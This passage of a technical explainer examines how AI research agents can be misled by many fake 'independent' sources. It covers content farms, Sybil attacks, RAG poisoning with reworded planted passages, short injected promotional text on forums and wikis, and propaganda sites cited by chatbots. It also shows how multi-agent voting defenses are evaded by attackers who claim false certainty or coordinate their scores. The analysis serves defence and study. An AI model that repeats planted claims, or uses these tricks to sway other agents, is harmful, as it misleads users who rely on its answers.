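The judge traces each source's support for the claim to its origin. Two pages have the same root if one reprints or merely paraphrases the other, if both repeat one press release, or if both draw on the same dataset. Near-identical wording, the same unusual figures and phrases like "according to the company" are clues to a shared root. Two reporters who separately interview witnesses to one event count as two roots, because each could catch the other's mistakes. A roundup of other outlets' stories has no root of its own. Zhao and colleagues found that counting different websites was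 useless as a test of independence because real answers almost always passed it.

The smaller judge, with four billion parameters, gave exactly the right overall grade to 83.9% of test answers. That grade covers missing citations and the handling of conflicts as well as independence. On independence alone it scored 0.888, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and a model twice the size scored 0.897. These scores may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the test answers were mostly in Chinese and came from one service, and human reviewers removed 332 cases where they disagreed with the stronger models that had checked the grades. The test also didn't include pages designed to hide their common origin.

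Zhao and colleagues then used the judge to train a model that writes answers from a fixed set of documents. The model's average grade rose from 2.83 to 4.19 out of 7, but 172 of its 512 answers still stopped at the independence test. If an agent's documents all trace back to one root, better writing can't add a second, so the agent has to search again or report that it has only one. An agent trained this way may also learn to present reprints as corroboration when the judge fails to detect them.

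### Links, dates, owners and signatures

An agent can use more than the text of the pages. As the previous section showed, it can't always tell a copy from an independent report by the text, and an operator can deliberately make copies look different.

The simplest step is to follow each page's citations back to someone with first-hand evidence. Two of the recall pages lead to the regulator's notice. If the operator's six pages cite only one another, their citations never lead to a source outside the group. The agent also has to read the cited page, because a false page can link to a genuine laboratory report that doesn't support its claim.

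Dates can show who copied whom, since a page can't copy one that didn't exist yet. But publishers choose the dates their pages display, and an archived copy proves only that a page existed by a certain day, not when it first went up. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing accuracy as well. If the claims two sources share are much more accurate than the rest of what one of them publishes, that source is probably the copier.

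Domain registrations, company records or a shared advertising account may show that two sites have the same owner. A shared hosting company is weak evidence of this because thousands of unrelated sites use the same one. Finding no connection is also weak evidence that the owners are different, since a careful operator can register each site under a different name. Common ownership matters most when the owner has a stake in the answer. Sites with the same owner can still report independently, as when two newspapers in one group send separate reporters to the same event.

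A digital signature proves that the holder of a key issued a text and that nobody has altered it since. If every reprint of the regulator's notice kept the regulator's signature, an agent could easily group the reprints. But the operator can sign the texts on six sites with six different keys, so the signatures alone would not show that the texts share an origin.

*Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that records everyone who has passed on a claim. The idea comes from Islamic scholars, who judge reports about the Prophet Muhammad partly by their chains of narrators. A weak claim gains credibility if a second chain supports it and the two chains share no narrator, AI model family or original source. When the sources were two textbooks by different authors and publishers, the system credited corroboration in all 104 cases. This result is little indication of whether the system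 can reject false corroboration, and according to the paper, a 100% rate is weak evidence without a test of that ability.

### The vote by roots

The agent can now repeat the vote on the ten recall pages and give each root one vote:

| Root | Pages | Vote by page | Vote by root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 6 | 6 for "safe" | 1 for "safe" |
| Regulator | 2 | 2 for "recalled" | 1 for "recalled" |
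| Hospital | 1 | 1 for "recalled" | 1 for "recalled" |
| Laboratory | 1 | 1 for "recalled" | 1 for "recalled" |
| Result | 10 | 6–4 for "safe" | 3–1 for "recalled" |

Counting roots instead of pages also brings the example back within the limits of the voting theorem, which requires n ≥ 2f + 1. Six hostile pages out of ten violate that condition, but they trace to one root out of four, so the condition holds as long as the other three roots are right.

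An agent that isn't sure how to group pages can give some of them partial votes. In Dong and colleagues' method, if the program is 99% sure that two pages are linked and copiers copy 80% of their values, each further page in a group counts about a fifth as much as the one before. The operator's six pages then get 1.26 votes in total, and the four recall pages get 3.21.

Some pages have no traceable root. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), which deals with agents that keep a memory of past findings, treats two claims as independent only if each has at least one recognized root and they share none. Under this rule, six pages of unknown origin can't corroborate each other, even if nothing links them. This is a sensible default for an agent under attack, because the attacker gains nothing by hiding where the pages came from. But it also means the agent disregards an honest witness whose identity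 it can't establish.

### False splits and false merges

A false split happens when the agent treats pages from one origin as if they came from several. If it sorts the operator's six pages into three groups, the vote is tied three to three. With four groups, "safe" wins four to three. The theorem's guarantee no longer holds, because the operator has more votes than the designer allowed for.

The opposite mistake is a false merge, in which the agent treats independent sources as one. The regulator, the hospital and the laboratory may all mention the same batch number and use the same technical terms. If the agent decides that they share a root, their three honest votes count as one and the result is a tie. If it merges only the hospital and the laboratory, "recalled" still wins by two to one, but one more error can erase that lead.

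Reducing the number of missed links between pages that share a root tends to increase the number of false links between pages that don't, and vice versa. Suppose the agent compares pages in pairs, detects 80% of the pairs that share a root, and groups pages whenever a chain of detected links connects them. The operator's six pages then end up together more than 99% of the time, even though the agent misses some of the fifteen links between them. But the ten pages also form 29 pairs with different roots. If the agent wrongly links 3% of such pairs, there is a 59% chance of at least one false merge.

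The agent could instead require a detected link between every two pages in a group. This makes false merges rarer, but the agent would then detect all fifteen of the operator's links only about 4% of the time. These figures assume that errors on different pairs are independent, but an attacker will try to make them occur together.

An attacker can also cause a false merge on purpose. The operator could publish a seventh page that quotes long passages from both the hospital and the laboratory and then declares the product safe. A program that links pages by similar text may connect the two honest sources through this page and count them as one. To prevent this, the agent should trace the support for each claim separately. The seventh page quotes the hospital, but its claim that the product is safe doesn't come from the hospital.

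Correctly merging reports that share a root can still discard useful evidence, because one report may add to another. Bara notes that knowing the roots isn't enough to determine how much weight each report deserves. If the regulator examined the hospital's cases and also tested some capsules, its notice adds evidence to the hospital's report. Because the two share a root, *Stored Is Not Supported* would not treat them as independent. The partial votes that Dong and colleagues use would be fairer here, although the agent has to estimate how much of the notice is new.

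As a safeguard, the agent can repeat the vote with other plausible groupings. The recall verdict holds if the agent splits the two copies of the regulator's notice, or merges any two of the three honest roots. It fails if the six "safe" pages actually have four or more roots. The agent should therefore use its next searches to find out who wrote those six pages. If it can't, it can tell the user that the verdict depends on the pages having a common author.

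### What provenance cannot prove

Tracing can show that two sources share an origin, but failing to find one doesn't show that they are independent. The agent may have missed the connection, or the connection may not appear in any document. For example, the hospital and the laboratory could have bought the same faulty test kit. Both would then report contamination that isn't there, even though neither copied the other and every record would show two separate origins.

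Sources who share a motive can tell similar stories without ever meeting if each learns what their interviewers hope to hear. The CIA suspected that Curveball invented his story to obtain permanent asylum, and one of the informants who seemed to confirm it was also an asylum seeker.

Provenance can't prove that a source is honest about where its information came from. If a publisher states on a page that its own reporter visited a factory, a signature on the page proves only who published the statement. Bara treats getting sources to be truthful about their origins as a separate problem from getting them to be truthful about the facts. An agent can sometimes test a claim about origin against records that the source doesn't control, such as the factory's visitor log or a laboratory's list of completed tests. A complete chain of signatures would have correctly traced Curveball's reports to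 the engineer who made them, but it took travel records to show that he hadn't been where he claimed.

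## Content farms and the cost of faking independent sources

If the agent counts roots instead of pages, an operator gains no advantage from running six sites, as long as the agent can tell that one party runs them all. The operator can respond by paying for sites that look unrelated, each with its own registered owner, writing style and supposed evidence. The recall verdict then depends on how many convincing fake roots the operator can afford.

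### One party, many identities

Computer scientists met this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' machines store each other's files. Such networks keep several copies of each file in case some machines are hostile, but the copies give no protection if one machine poses as several and receives them all. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved that nobody can rule this out without a trusted authority to certify identities, except under conditions that no large network meets.

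The proof assumes conditions that favor the defender, in which every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption. A participant can then decide whether to accept a stranger by relying on a trusted agency, a direct test, or the word of participants it has already accepted.

A direct test must use a task that one party can't easily do twice at once, such as solving a computing puzzle. The tester sends a random number, and the stranger must find two more numbers such that a hash function (a standard scrambling calculation) turns all three into a result ending in a set number of binary zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, while checking a solution takes one calculation.

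The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with fifty times that machine's computing power can pass as fifty machines. The tester also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can use one computer to solve puzzles for any number of identities, one after another. Tests of storage space avoid this problem because the tester can keep asking for parts of the stored data, but honest machines must then give up most of their disk space.

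Vouching is weaker still. If participants accept any newcomer that q accepted members vouch for, an attacker with q identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker who can pass the tests for only one identity at a time can gain several if honest participants run their tests at different times. The attacker gives a different name to each group of q honest participants, so with twelve of them and q = 3, it gets four names. A system built to tolerate a third of its identities being hostile would then tolerate only a twelfth of its participants being hostile.

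Links and citations serve as endorsements on the web. If an agent trusts any page that two trusted pages cite, a content farm operator who controls two trusted pages can make the agent trust all the farm's other pages.

Douceur pointed out that networks which identify machines by internet address or domain name implicitly rely on ICANN, which coordinates both. An agent that gives each domain one vote also relies on ICANN, but domain sellers will sell one customer any number of names. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that researchers cite trusted certification more often than any other remedy. It also noted that the certifying authority must give each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur offered no method for ensuring this.

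### A bound on f is a bound on a budget

The voting theorems assume a fixed number f of hostile inputs, but on the open web an attacker can buy more. If a convincing fake root costs c and the attacker will spend at most B, then f is B/c, rounded down.

Suppose a fake root costs $500 and the attacker will spend $2,000. The attacker can then buy four, so f = 4, and a simple vote needs nine roots, five of them honest. If cheap generated text cuts the cost to $50, the same budget buys 40 fake roots, and the vote needs 41 honest ones. The theorem still holds, but few supplements have 41 honest roots. A designer who sets f = 4 is assuming that nobody with an interest in the answer will pay for a fifth fake root.

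Published accounts of faking sources differ widely in the time and money involved. The articles about the fictional Apollo-9 wristband took one afternoon. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a supposed American think tank that published a hundred "reports", with more than half a million words, in nine days. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, the advertising firm that built it received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. If the payment also covered other work, the site cost less. Seventy-three of the reports appeared within two days and none had a byline, so the firm evidently did not spend the money on making them look like the work of independent researchers.

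The attacker's budget depends on what the false answer is worth to the attacker. A designer can estimate that for a supplement maker with stock to sell, but not for a government or someone with a grudge.

### Six passages in different words

Varied wording is one of the cheapest ways to make a single author look like several. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, measured how much it helps. For each of 500 factual questions, they gave a language model ten passages. Six supported the same false answer, two supported the right one and two were filler. In one version the six false passages were almost identical, and in the other each used different words. The model, Qwen2.5-72B, responded as follows:

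| Response | Near-identical false passages | Varied false passages |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| The attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The near-identical passages reduced accuracy as much as the reworded ones, but rewording gave the attacker more control over what the model said instead of the correct answer. An operator who only wants to keep users from hearing about a recall might be content with either. The scoring was strict, so some of the answers counted as "other" were probably correct but worded unexpectedly.

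A filter that measured word overlap between passages caught every near-identical group and none of the varied ones. Lee and Kim also tried comparing embeddings, which capture meaning better. One setting caught 85.8% of the varied groups and wrongly flagged 1.8% of pairs of honest passages on the same topic. A stricter setting caught 98.6% but flagged 12.1% of the honest pairs.

Those error rates add up across many pairs. If errors are again assumed to be independent, the 29 pairs of recall pages with different roots would include at least one false merge 41% of the time at a 1.8% error rate and 98% of the time at a 12.1% rate.

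Luo and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own defense. In their experiment, planted pages introduced a made-up measure for comparing products, and the attacker's product became the top pick in 16–28% of research reports. Their defense, provenance tagging, kept the reports useful, but an attacker could get past it by spreading the planted content over several sites.

### Fake support and rare checks

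Bi and colleagues added 770 fake pages promoting invented brands to 72,039 real pages, then asked ten agents for shopping advice on 120 questions. They repeated the test with three increasingly convincing versions of the fake pages, keeping the number of pages constant. The simplest version was a personal or forum post that only made a claim about the brand. The second put the same claim in a natural-looking guide, ranking or review. The third added ratings, certificates, reports and customer feedback.

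The fooled rate counts only runs in which the agent came across a target fake brand, and gives the share in which it went on to recommend one. The table shows this rate in percent, with an ordinary prompt and then with one that warned the agent about poisoned evidence:

| Agent | Bare claim | Guide or review | Apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 → 17 | 39 → 20 | 52 → 33 |
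| GPT-5.6-sol | 33 → 33 | 48 → 49 | 47 → 43 |
| Kimi-K3 | 38 → 11 | 32 → 24 | 36 → 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 → 36 | 59 → 43 | 69 → 60 |
| Average of all ten | 43 → 29 | 48 → 36 | 51 → 39 |

On average, elaborate support fooled agents more often than a bare claim did, though this didn't hold for every agent. The warning helped Kimi-K3 a lot and GPT-5.6-sol hardly at all. Letting a model reason before answering cut the fooled rate by 9 to 20 percentage points in the two models Bi and colleagues tested this way.

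In about 2% of runs with the ordinary prompt and 17% with the warning, the agent searched for independent evidence about the fake brand and then opened a new page that the attacker had not planted. These rates were about the same whichever version of the fake pages the agent had seen, so the elaborate pages didn't discourage checking.

An agent recovers when it starts to treat the fake brand as a real candidate, then checks it and leaves it out of the final recommendation. With the warning, agents that checked recovered in 81.8% of cases for bare claims and 66.7% for each of the other two versions, though these percentages come from only 11, 9 and 3 cases. Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely leads to recovery, but their own counts suggest otherwise, since 17 of the 23 checks led to recovery. The bigger problem seems to be that agents rarely check.

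### Text on someone else's page

An attacker can avoid the cost of building a site by adding text to a page that agents already use. Zhang and colleagues found that 17–23% of the pages retrieved by three open-source research agents came from platforms such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where users supply the content. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages for differently worded questions on a topic.

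For each topic, the researchers chose the page that came up most often and added about 13 words promoting something fictional. They changed only the copy the agent received, not the live web. The agents' reports mentioned the fictional item in 38–51% of runs where the search engine returned the page, and in 22–37% of all runs. The paper's summary describes the 38–51% range as the share of all reports that cited the text, but the detailed results show that it covers only runs where the page came up.

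When the page came up, agents mentioned a fictional alternative to a well-known roadside assistance club in 45–100% of reports, but a fictional cryptocurrency investment in only 0–30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more skeptical of unknown cryptocurrencies.

They also tested the agent on 460 questions about medical supplements, adapted from online forums. It came across the planted text in 21.5% of runs and mentioned a nonexistent compound in 10%. By then, moderators of a supplements forum had acknowledged that people were attempting such attacks, and had changed their rules.

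These edits are hard to handle for an agent that counts roots. If it treats a whole forum as one root, an attacker gets at most one vote there, but all the honest people who post there also get at most one vote between them. If it treats each author as a root, the attacker can get more votes by using more accounts.

### Propaganda networks and chatbots

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Some researchers feared that the network published so much mainly to influence AI models.

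Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this later in 2025 in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their small test of four chatbots, about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and about 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. They attributed the references mainly to a lack of reliable coverage of particular topics, which leaves few other sources for a search to find.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions asked. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends using leading questions and prompts that imitate people trying to spread a falsehood, as a way to test chatbots where the stakes are highest. An ordinary user would therefore probably see fewer false answers than NewsGuard's tests produce. The same applies to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which found that ten chatbots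 repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

A later test was more encouraging. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment by NPR and NewsGuard that used 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed that the story was true. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results. They cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines listed those outlets.

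NPR also quotes Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whose working paper found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This fits Alyukov and colleagues' explanation. A scarcity of reliable sources also made the Apollo-9 easy to promote.

One mistake in the NPR test shows that an attacker can forge a root as well as build one. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published the story, but pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated it. An agent that traced the claim on those sites to its stated origin would have credited a respected magazine, unless it also looked for the story on the magazine's own site. Meta AI mentioned in its sixth paragraph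 that it had found no official confirmation.

### Partisan sites that pose as local news

Imitating a local newspaper is an established tactic. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) reported that a third of chatbot responses repeated stories from fake local news sites created in Moscow. American partisans were also imitating local newspapers before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

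NewsGuard tested seven chatbots that September. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site posing as local news, and that only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The questions were about candidates and issues these sites had covered, according to an excerpt from the analysts' article in SEJ's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026), so the share for election questions in general is probably lower. NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

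Huo's NPR report *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) described ten sites that each promoted one Democrat in a close race for the House of Representatives. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, claimed to report on southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about the same candidate. The security firm VisionHeight linked the ten to a group of 37 sites. NPR couldn't find out who ran them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its test responses, about half.

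The network needed few sites for any one race, because little else online answered the question so directly. But anyone who opened the Beacon's other stories could see what it was for. Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so a search system can apparently exclude them without knowing who owns them.

A single site can also dominate chatbot answers without posing as several. *The Washington Post* tested chatbots on election questions and found that ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, a reference site that one person built with AI, in 22% of its answers. Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes these results and describes the site as designed to influence questions about the election. Claude initially used established nonprofit voter guides, but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in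 the *Post*'s second round of tests.

### Raising the price of a root

Designers can make fake roots more expensive, but each method also shuts out some honest sources:

| Defense | What it assumes | Whom it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on votes per owner | The agent can find the real owner | Separate newsrooms or authors under one owner |
| A minimum site age | Attackers won't prepare early or buy old sites | New publications and first-time witnesses |
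| Trust passed along links | Trusted pages rarely link to hostile ones | Honest pages that few others link to |
| A list of approved sites | Whoever compiles the list chooses well, and the sites stay secure | Everyone the compiler doesn't know |
| Verified identity | An authority gives each party only one credential | Anonymous sources and people without documents |

A limit per owner stops only careless operators. The owner of the 37 sites would have evaded it, since even reporters couldn't identify them.

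Requiring websites to be old adds little to the cost of each fake source, because an attacker can wait for a hundred sites to age at the same time. The only extra expense per site is keeping it online. An age requirement therefore works best against someone who needs a false answer quickly and hasn't prepared, which might describe a supplement maker surprised by a recall. A political campaign knows the election date years ahead, so it has time to age its sites.

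Link-based trust does better because adding new sites doesn't create more trust. In TrustRank, which Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed in 2004, trust spreads from vetted pages. Each page passes on a fixed share of its trust, typically 85%, divided equally among the pages it links to.

Suppose the regulator's page starts with a trust of 1 and links to five pages. Each receives 0.17. If one of the five links to ten pages, including one of the operator's, the operator's page receives about 0.014. The operator can spread this trust by linking the six sites to one another, but their total can't exceed 0.014/0.15, or about 0.10. This limit doesn't depend on the number of sites, and it is lower than the 0.17 that a single page receives from the regulator's link.

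That protection works only if the agent adds up the pages' trust. If it instead gives a full vote to every page above some minimum level of trust, the operator can divide the trust among several pages that each just exceed the minimum. The operator can also try to get more links from trusted pages by buying them or posting them in comments.

SybilGuard, which Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues published in 2006, uses links between people who know each other. Each member randomly pairs each incoming link with an outgoing one and keeps that pairing, so the links form fixed routes through the network. One member accepts another if their routes meet. An attacker can invent any number of members, but the fake members' routes can reach honest people only through the few real friendships the attacker has made. Routes that cross the same friendship in the same direction merge, which limits how many fake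 members can be accepted.

In a network of n honest members, the number of fakes that can pass per friendship grows roughly as √n × log n, which can mean thousands in a network of a million people. A storage network that size can tolerate them, but three or four roots may decide an agent's vote. The method also assumes that honest members are well connected to each other, so it tends to reject people from small, isolated communities. Web links are even less suitable than friendships, because anyone can link to a stranger's page.

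An approved list is the strongest of these methods against newly made sites, since the operator can't add a site to it. It is also the bluntest, and would probably exclude patients who notice contamination before any hospital does. Blocking a few risky platforms is milder. When Zhang and colleagues blocked one research agent from eight sites with user-supplied content, it retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question, down from 12.5. An automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but they caution that this score mostly reflects how well the model writes and may not reflect the loss of people's firsthand experience.

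Verified identity proves who published something, but the agent still has to work out whether the publishers are independent. Ten verified employees of the supplement maker are not independent sources, because they share an employer. An attacker can also pay real people to lend their names, which costs more than inventing people but may still be affordable.

### How many fake roots overturn the recall

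With three honest roots reporting the recall, the result depends on how many roots the operator's six sites appear to have and on the lead the agent requires before it answers:

| Operator's apparent roots | Recalled–safe | Any lead is enough | A lead of two is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–1 | Recalled | Recalled |
| 2 | 3–2 | Recalled | No answer |
| 3 | 3–3 | No answer | No answer |
| 4 | 3–4 | Safe | No answer |
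| 5 | 3–5 | Safe | Safe |

Under a simple vote, the operator must add three convincing fake roots to get the answer "safe". If the regulator relied only on the hospital's cases, the honest side has only two roots, and the operator needs to add only two fake ones.

If the agent requires a lead of two, the operator needs four extra roots instead of three to produce a false "safe", but one extra root is now enough to keep the agent from reporting the recall. The operator may care little which of these happens, because a customer who hears nothing about a recall may go on taking the supplement. An agent that can't reach a verdict should therefore tell the user that some sources report a recall.

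The table also shows roughly how much each root must cost to deter the operator. Suppose another month of sales is worth $30,000 to the operator. Under the simple vote, buying three roots is unprofitable only if each costs more than $10,000. If the operator can reuse the same sites to defend twenty products of similar value, each root has to cost more than $200,000. Exposure adds to the operator's costs, since the operator has to replace any site that agents learn to ignore.

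Finding more honest roots also makes the attack more expensive. With ten honest roots instead of three, the operator needs ten extra roots to win a simple vote, so the attack becomes unprofitable for one product if each extra root costs just $3,000. For an obscure supplement, there may be no more honest roots to find.

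## Using several agents as voters

A designer who can't find more honest original sources can still have more agents read the available ones. If most of the agents work correctly, they can outvote one that misreads a page, obeys an injected instruction or runs on a computer that an attacker controls, but they can't correct for a false page that all of them have read.

He and Yu measure a vote by the smallest number of faults that could decide it. If two votes out of three are enough, that number is one for three different models that read the same data, since a single fault in the data could affect all three. It is two for three copies of a single model that read data from separate origins, not counting any fault in the model itself.

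Voting systems for AI agents also need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Three recent designs leave that judgment to the agent that gives the answer, to the agents that receive it, or to a separate panel of evaluators.

### Votes weighted by confidence

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, propose CP-WBFT, which stands for confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance. It works in three steps:

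1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent looks at the answers of the agents it has links to, and switches to a neighbor's answer if the neighbor has a higher score.
3. For each answer, the system averages the scores of the agents that now support it. The answer with the highest average wins, and the number of supporters only breaks ties.

The simpler way to get the score is to ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer. The other is to use a small classifier that estimates whether the answer is correct from the model's internal activations while it writes. Zheng and colleagues trained the classifier on answers they had already marked right or wrong. In tests, it correctly classified about 85% of answers to math problems and 93–95% of responses to questions about safety.

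In the last step, one agent can override the majority if it is more confident. If six agents say "recalled" with a confidence of 0.90 and one says "safe" with 0.95, "safe" wins. In a network that links every agent to every other, the six would already have switched to "safe" in the previous step.

In the main experiment, six of the seven agents were "malicious". With the classifier and a fully connected network, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14% to 100% on both math and safety questions. Stated confidence raised the share less, from 70% to 90% on math and from 26% to 30% on safety. When a malicious agent sat at the center of a star-shaped network and all messages passed through it, the share on safety questions fell from 17% to 4%.

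### Six malicious agents out of seven

The malicious agents were weaker models that tried to answer correctly, and nobody told them to lie. In the tests of stated confidence, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the six malicious ones were GPT-3.5-turbo. Before the agents exchanged messages on the math problems, 70% of all answers were right. Even if the honest agent made no mistakes, the malicious agents must have been right about 65% of the time.

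The classifier tests used Llama 3.1 8B as the honest agent and six copies of the older Llama 3 8B as the malicious ones. Zheng and colleagues picked ten questions per dataset on which the two models' performance differed clearly. The initial accuracy of 14% is about one in seven, which is consistent with only the honest agent being right. The six copies ran with the same settings and probably gave similar answers, so each question mainly tested whether the classifier would score one model's right answer above another model's wrong one. The classifier did so consistently, but this is little evidence of how the system would cope with six agents that deliberately lie.

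Zheng and colleagues describe their results as exceeding the classical limit, under which fewer than a third of the participants can be faulty (n ≥ 3f + 1). The limit means that with more faults than this, no procedure can guarantee agreement among the honest participants whatever the faulty ones do. It doesn't predict how often agents will solve math problems. A single successful strategy by the faulty participants is enough to break the guarantee, and weak models that are answering as well as they can aren't searching for one. With six malicious agents out of seven, there is also only one honest agent, so agreement among the honest agents is automatic.

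The harm hostile agents can do also depends on the task. Honest agents that can each solve a math problem will agree without exchanging messages, so hostile agents can do harm only if the honest ones listen to them. A lieutenant in the Byzantine generals problem can't work out the order by reasoning, because only the commander knows it. A researcher could recreate this difficulty by showing one agent a random number and asking the others to agree on what it was.

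The number game in *Can AI Agents Agree?* comes closer to this, since it has no right answer that an agent could work out alone. In hundreds of simulations, agents couldn't reliably reach a valid agreement even when none was hostile, and larger groups did worse.

### An attacker who claims to be certain

An attack well within the classical limit can defeat the stated-confidence version of CP-WBFT. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* points out that the method relies on hostile agents to report their confidence honestly. The paper tested it with seven agents, one of them an attacker that gave wrong answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, the agents' average accuracy in a fully connected network fell from 61.9% to zero, because under the method's rules any agent less than certain of its own answer adopts the attacker's,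 which leaves no other answer in the network.

The classifier version is harder to fool because an agent can't declare a high score for itself. But whoever computes the score needs each model's internal activations, and a hostile operator could send false ones. This version therefore suits a company that runs all the readers itself. Even then, it may not help against false pages, because a model that has accurately read six pages calling the supplement safe has little reason to be unsure of its answer.

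### Agents that judge what they receive

Self-Anchored Consensus, the design that the same paper proposes, ignores what senders claim about themselves. Each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. It then repeats these steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. It sends its current answer to its neighbors.
2. It scores the answers it receives by asking its own model whether each one is correct.
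3. It discards the lowest-scoring answers, up to a limit of F, but only those that score below its own.
4. It revises its answer in light of the remaining ones. The prompt tells the model to prefer high-scoring answers but lets it keep its own.

For any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group must include an agent with at least F + 1 neighbors outside that group, or the filtering can split the network. Seven fully connected agents meet this condition for F = 3.

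If no agent has more than F unreliable neighbors, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This guarantees only a minimum score, so its usefulness depends on how well the model scores answers. An overconfident agent may score correct answers below its own wrong one and discard them.

The experiments used seven agents and six rounds, which takes 91 model calls instead of the seven that a simple vote needs. The table shows how often the strongest honest agents were right before and after exchanging messages in a fully connected network, in percent:

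| Questions | Strong model | Attackers | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (100 problems) | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 81 → 50 | 81 → 78 |
| Commonsense (30 questions) | GPT-5 | 1 | 85 → 17 | 83 → 82 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78 → 0 | 74 → 67 |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 100 → 10 | 100 → 93 |

Self-Anchored Consensus prevented most of the damage. It also helped the weaker honest agents in some tests, raising their accuracy on the MATH problems from 26% to 34%, but the strong agents became slightly less accurate in all four tests. On HMMT-25, another mathematics contest, all four strong agents started with the right answer to every problem. Counting every agent's first answer would have given a correct majority of four to three each time, but after six rounds of discussion, the majority was right on 93% of problems.

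Discussion can make a group less accurate than a single agent when most of the group is hostile. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate questions about common misconceptions. A single agent working alone was right 70% of the time. The group was right 74% of the time with one hostile agent among the ten, and 44% of the time with nine.

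### Separate evaluators

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer the question and evaluator agents judge the answers. Jo and Park designed it to replace systems in which a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. In those systems, a hostile leader can waste a whole round, and a mediocre proposal can pass even when another agent has a better answer.

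The workers answer separately. Each evaluator then scores every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, including whether it contradicts known facts and whether its logic holds. The evaluators exchange their scores through a broadcast procedure that stops any of them from sending different scores to different evaluators.

Each evaluator combines the marks for an answer using the geometric median. One evaluator's five marks form a point in five-dimensional space, and the geometric median is the location with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' points. The answer with the best combined marks wins. All honest evaluators hold the same set of marks and use the same formula, so they pick the same winner after one exchange.

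DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for a system that needs a two-thirds majority to accept the leader's proposal and 50 for one that needs a simple majority. They didn't run those two systems, but assumed that the leader always proposes the lowest-ranked answer that could still pass, so the comparison probably overstates DecentLLMs' advantage.

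Jo and Park tested eight honest evaluators alongside varying numbers of hostile ones on a single question. The hostile evaluators gave full marks to a hostile worker's answer and zero to all the others. A correct answer still won with six hostile evaluators, but the hostile worker's answer won with seven, even though most of the evaluators were honest.

The geometric median guarantees only that a minority can't push the result arbitrarily far. That is little help when all marks lie between 0 and 20, because the ranking can change without any extreme result. The method probably failed because seven identical sets of marks all pull toward one point, while eight honest sets pull in slightly different directions and partly cancel out. Based on the marks that Jo and Park print for this question, an ordinary median of each answer's total would have kept two correct answers in first place, with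 66 out of 100 against 39 for the hostile worker's answer.

Unlike voting, evaluation can let a single good answer win even if most workers are wrong, but the evaluators have to recognize it. In Jo and Park's example, the evaluators ranked one wrong answer above two correct ones. They also see all the answers in one prompt, as do the agents in Self-Anchored Consensus when they score their neighbors, so an instruction in one answer could change the scores of the others. Neither experiment covers this attack, because Jo and Park's hostile workers inserted advertisements and wrong numbers, and the attackers in Self-Anchored Consensus replayed a weak model's answers.

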